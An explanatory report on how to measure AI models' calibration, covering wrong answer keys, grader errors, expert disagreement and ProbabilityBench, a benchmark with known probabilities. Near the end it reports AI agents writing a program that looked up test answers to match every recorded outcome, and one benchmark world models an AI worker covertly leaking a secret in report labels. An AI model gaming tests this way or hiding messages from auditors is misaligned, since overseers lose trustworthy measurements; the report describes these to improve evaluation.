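The ratio in the last column is nearly the same for every model, as the formula predicts if a is close to 0 and b is about 0.62 for all of them. Three models that were almost tied before the audit are six points apart after it. If each model's average confidence matched its accuracy after the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol would have looked overconfident by 31 points on the original questions and Qwen3.8-27B by 15.

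The comparison is imperfect because the two columns cover different questions. The auditors also checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed, so flawed questions that it passed are still in the set, which favours that model. Ansari and colleagues report corrected accuracies but not corrected calibration errors.

### Errors on hard questions

Wrong answer keys tend to be on hard questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 keys. It saw the question, the choices and the key, but not the other models' answers, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood.

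| Questions | Number audited | Objections that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models missed it, and at least eight agreed on another answer | 94 | 59 | 63% |
| Other questions that all twelve missed, and a random sample that all twelve solved | 73 | 6 | 8% |

When most models agree on an answer that the key rejects, it is therefore reasonable to suspect the key. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the auditor is also a language model and may share the others' mistakes. The flagged questions have been released for clinicians to review. In the first group, only six of the 60 objections were to wrong or outdated answers. The other 54 were to questions that were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer, so many flawed questions have no single right answer to put in the key.

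A correction that uses one overall error rate fails when the errors in the answer key are concentrated on hard questions. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions, of which 1% have wrong keys, and 200 hard ones, of which 21% do, so that 5% of all the keys are wrong. A calibrated model has 95% confidence in its answers to the easy questions and 60% in its answers to the hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
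|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and true accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Answers marked right | 94.1% | 47.4% |
| After dividing by 0.95 | 99.0% | 49.9% |

After the correction, the model looks underconfident on the easy questions, where it had looked almost perfectly calibrated, and it still looks 10 points overconfident on the hard ones. Its ECE rises from 3.3 points to 5.2.

A scorer can fix this by estimating the error rate separately for each level of confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* points out that a noise-corrected ECE needs only the average error rate in each confidence bin, which is much easier to find than the individual wrong labels. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore sample randomly from every bin instead of checking the questions that look suspicious.

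Stated confidence gives only a weak hint about which questions are flawed. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, but their confidence on the faulty versions had still been far too high. On the questions with revised problems or answers, only 14% of GPT-5.2's answers matched the original key, and its calibration error was 63.

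### Automated graders

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader can misjudge whether a free-form answer matches it. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18. The model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the benchmark's automatic rule gave it no credit.

Across all six benchmarks, the auditors blamed the benchmark's materials for 194 of 308 apparent errors, the grader for 95 and the model for 19. These counts cover only audited failures, so they don't directly give the grader's error rate. For four of the benchmarks, however, it is possible to estimate how often the grader rejected a right answer, assuming that the answers it accepted were right.

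| Benchmark | Grader | Well-posed questions that the model answered correctly | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Language model | 108 | 4 (4%) |
| UGPhysics | Rules, helped by a language model | 81 | 3 (4%) |
| PHYBench | Rules | 84 | 40 (48%) |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 48 (65%) |

A model that was right 95% of the time when it stated 95% confidence would appear right about 91% of the time with either of the first two graders, and about 50% with PHYBench's rules. The estimates count a question as accepted if the grader passed any attempt, so the rejection rate for single attempts may be higher. The auditors examined only rejected answers, so the figures provide no estimate of a, the rate at which the graders pass wrong answers.

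Language models are flexible graders, but their grades can be unstable. Haas and colleagues had a model grade each answer ten times, then read the answers whose grades varied most. The grader was often inconsistent about approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, and hedged replies. For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the answer key was 8,282, and the grader marked 8,333 wrong. Haas and colleagues now accept anything between 8,199 and 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points.

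Graders can distort measured calibration even when they treat every model alike. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* corrected a rule about units that had lowered every model's score by 0.05 to 2.62 points. Removing the flagged medical questions raised all twelve models' accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their order. Such errors can have little effect on a leaderboard, which only compares models with one another, but they change measured calibration because it compares each model's accuracy with its stated confidence.

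### When people disagree

For some tasks, the answer key is a majority vote. Khan Academy, an education organisation, has a chatbot that asks students to explain their mathematical reasoning. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three experts judge whether students met each of seven criteria and used the majority judgment as the right answer. The experts were unanimous on 1,887 of the 2,100 decisions and split two to one on the other 213. Three small models made the same judgments and stated the probability that each was correct.

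| Model | Average confidence, unanimous | Average confidence, split | ECE, unanimous | ECE, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.9% | 83.3% | 0.051 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0.066 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.4% | 76.9% | 0.094 | 0.180 |

Claude Haiku's ECE over all the decisions was 0.042, lower than in either group, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. If it was overconfident throughout the split decisions, it matched the majority on about 62% of them and about 95% of the unanimous ones, which makes it slightly underconfident where the experts agreed and very overconfident where they didn't. A few hundredths of the 0.209 ECE on the split decisions are probably chance, since that group is small.

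Burleigh suggests that the majority answer is sometimes wrong on the split decisions, so the models' uncertainty about them is partly appropriate. How much of Claude Haiku's overconfidence this explains depends on the experts' error rates. If each expert independently misjudges an item with probability e, a two-to-one vote for the wrong answer has probability 3e²(1 − e) and one for the right answer has probability 3e(1 − e)², so the majority in a split is wrong with probability e. If e were the same for every item, a split rate of 10% would imply that e is about 3.5%, and wrong majorities would explain almost none of the overconfidence. They would explain all of it if e were about 31% on the items that split. The true error rate on those items probably lies in between, because some student answers are harder to judge than others.

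Baan and colleagues (2022) go further, arguing in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against the majority answer is the wrong test when people genuinely disagree. In the earlier example of online comments, a model that always reports 100% confidence gets a perfect ECE of 0 on this test, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers on each item. They suggest checking whether the two distributions match, whether they rank the possible answers in the same order, and whether they are equally uncertain. If readers split six to four over a comment, a model that assigns 60% to the majority answer matches them exactly, and one that assigns it 100% is off by 40 points.

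Disagreement among the experts would not explain Claude Haiku's overconfidence. When three experts split two to one, a judgment that matches the majority agrees with two-thirds of them, and one that doesn't agrees with one-third. If the model matched the majority on 62% of these items, it agreed with 54% of the experts on average, which is even further below its stated confidence of 83%. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because three votes are a crude measure of expert opinion. Even if 90% of all experts would agree about an item, a panel of three would split 27% of the time.

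A deeper objection is that the share of people who hold an opinion can differ from the probability that it is right. Suppose four in ten doctors think a mole is cancerous, but laboratory tests find cancer in only 10% of moles like it. The patient needs to know the 10% figure. People can also agree and be wrong, as when they share a popular misconception.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If the vote shares were the true probabilities, they would determine the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, but an existing AI model has a lower error rate than that. Ushio and colleagues explain that people labelled pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels effectively came from the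 full-sized ones. The votes therefore measured how hard the shrunken pictures were to recognise.

The spread of human answers is a good target when the question is about people's opinions, such as whether readers will find a comment abusive. For a question whose answer doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a mole is cancerous, the target should be that answer, even if it is expensive to find. Khan Academy's criteria fall in between. The rubric defines what a student has to show, but applying it takes judgment, so a careful review of the split decisions would settle some but not all of them.

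### Tasks with known probabilities

Another way to avoid errors in the record is to invent the world that the questions describe. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three such worlds, about peer review, loan defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. Each world has hidden factors with known probabilities and a fixed rule that determines the outcome. The model reads a short memo that reveals only some of the factors, then states the probability of the outcome. Dai and colleagues calculate the exact probability by adding up the probabilities of every combination of factors that fits the memo and finding the share of that total in which the outcome occurs.

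In the leaking worker example, the secret is one letter of the alphabet. The worker labels each report with 16 random letters, and half the time it replaces the letter at a certain position with the secret. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of m letters.

1. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter at that position is certain to be one of the m.
2. If it didn't, the letter is one of the m with probability m/26.
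3. When the letter is one of the m, the chance of a leak is therefore 1/(1 + m/26) = 26/(26 + m).

This is 96.3% with m = 1 and 76.5% with m = 8. If the letter is not one of the m, the chance is zero. The memo doesn't explain the position rule, so models have to work it out from examples and their outcomes.

Dai and colleagues score each probability by its KL divergence, which is how much worse its expected log score is than that of the exact probability. A forecast of 95% when the exact chance is 76.5% has a divergence of 0.198. They compared sixteen models, eight of them "decision models" built to return probabilities directly, and gave each 25 examples. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on the other two worlds. Decision models were usually the better value, and paying more did not consistently produce better probabilities.

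More examples didn't always help. In peer review, going from 0 to 50 examples reduced the average divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a decision model, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Dai and colleagues also used the benchmark to test an estimator of multicalibration error, the largest calibration discrepancy across many overlapping groups. When they gave it the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero, the estimate was above zero at every sample size, though it shrank as the sample grew. As with ECE, chance alone can make a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated.

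Small panels of labellers mislead in a similar way. If an item is truly fifty-fifty, two independent labels agree half the time, which makes the item look certain. Three labels, as in the Khan Academy data, all agree a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues found that a method could predict the results of small panels well and still give a poor estimate of the distribution of the true probabilities.

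Single recorded outcomes can also hide cheating. Dai and colleagues gave some AI agents the test answers and asked them to write a program that predicted the outcomes. One program for predicting loan defaults looked up the answers and matched every recorded outcome. Its expected accuracy against the exact probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% that the best honest predictor could achieve. Such a program could state 100% confidence every time and have an ECE of zero against the recorded outcomes.

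ProbabilityBench can't show whether a model is calibrated on real loans or papers. Its rules and probabilities are invented, and its memos use fixed phrases from which a program can recover every visible fact. Real documents are vaguer, and nobody knows which facts matter. A model could do well on the benchmark by learning simple rules from examples and still be overconfident about a real company's accounts.

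The benchmark also measures a different kind of uncertainty from that in most questions people ask a chatbot. The length of a river, for example, does not depend on chance. When a model gives a length with 80% confidence, the 80% describes how reliable its knowledge is, and no model of the world can supply an exact value to compare that 80% with. The scorer still has to collect many such answers and check them against a key.
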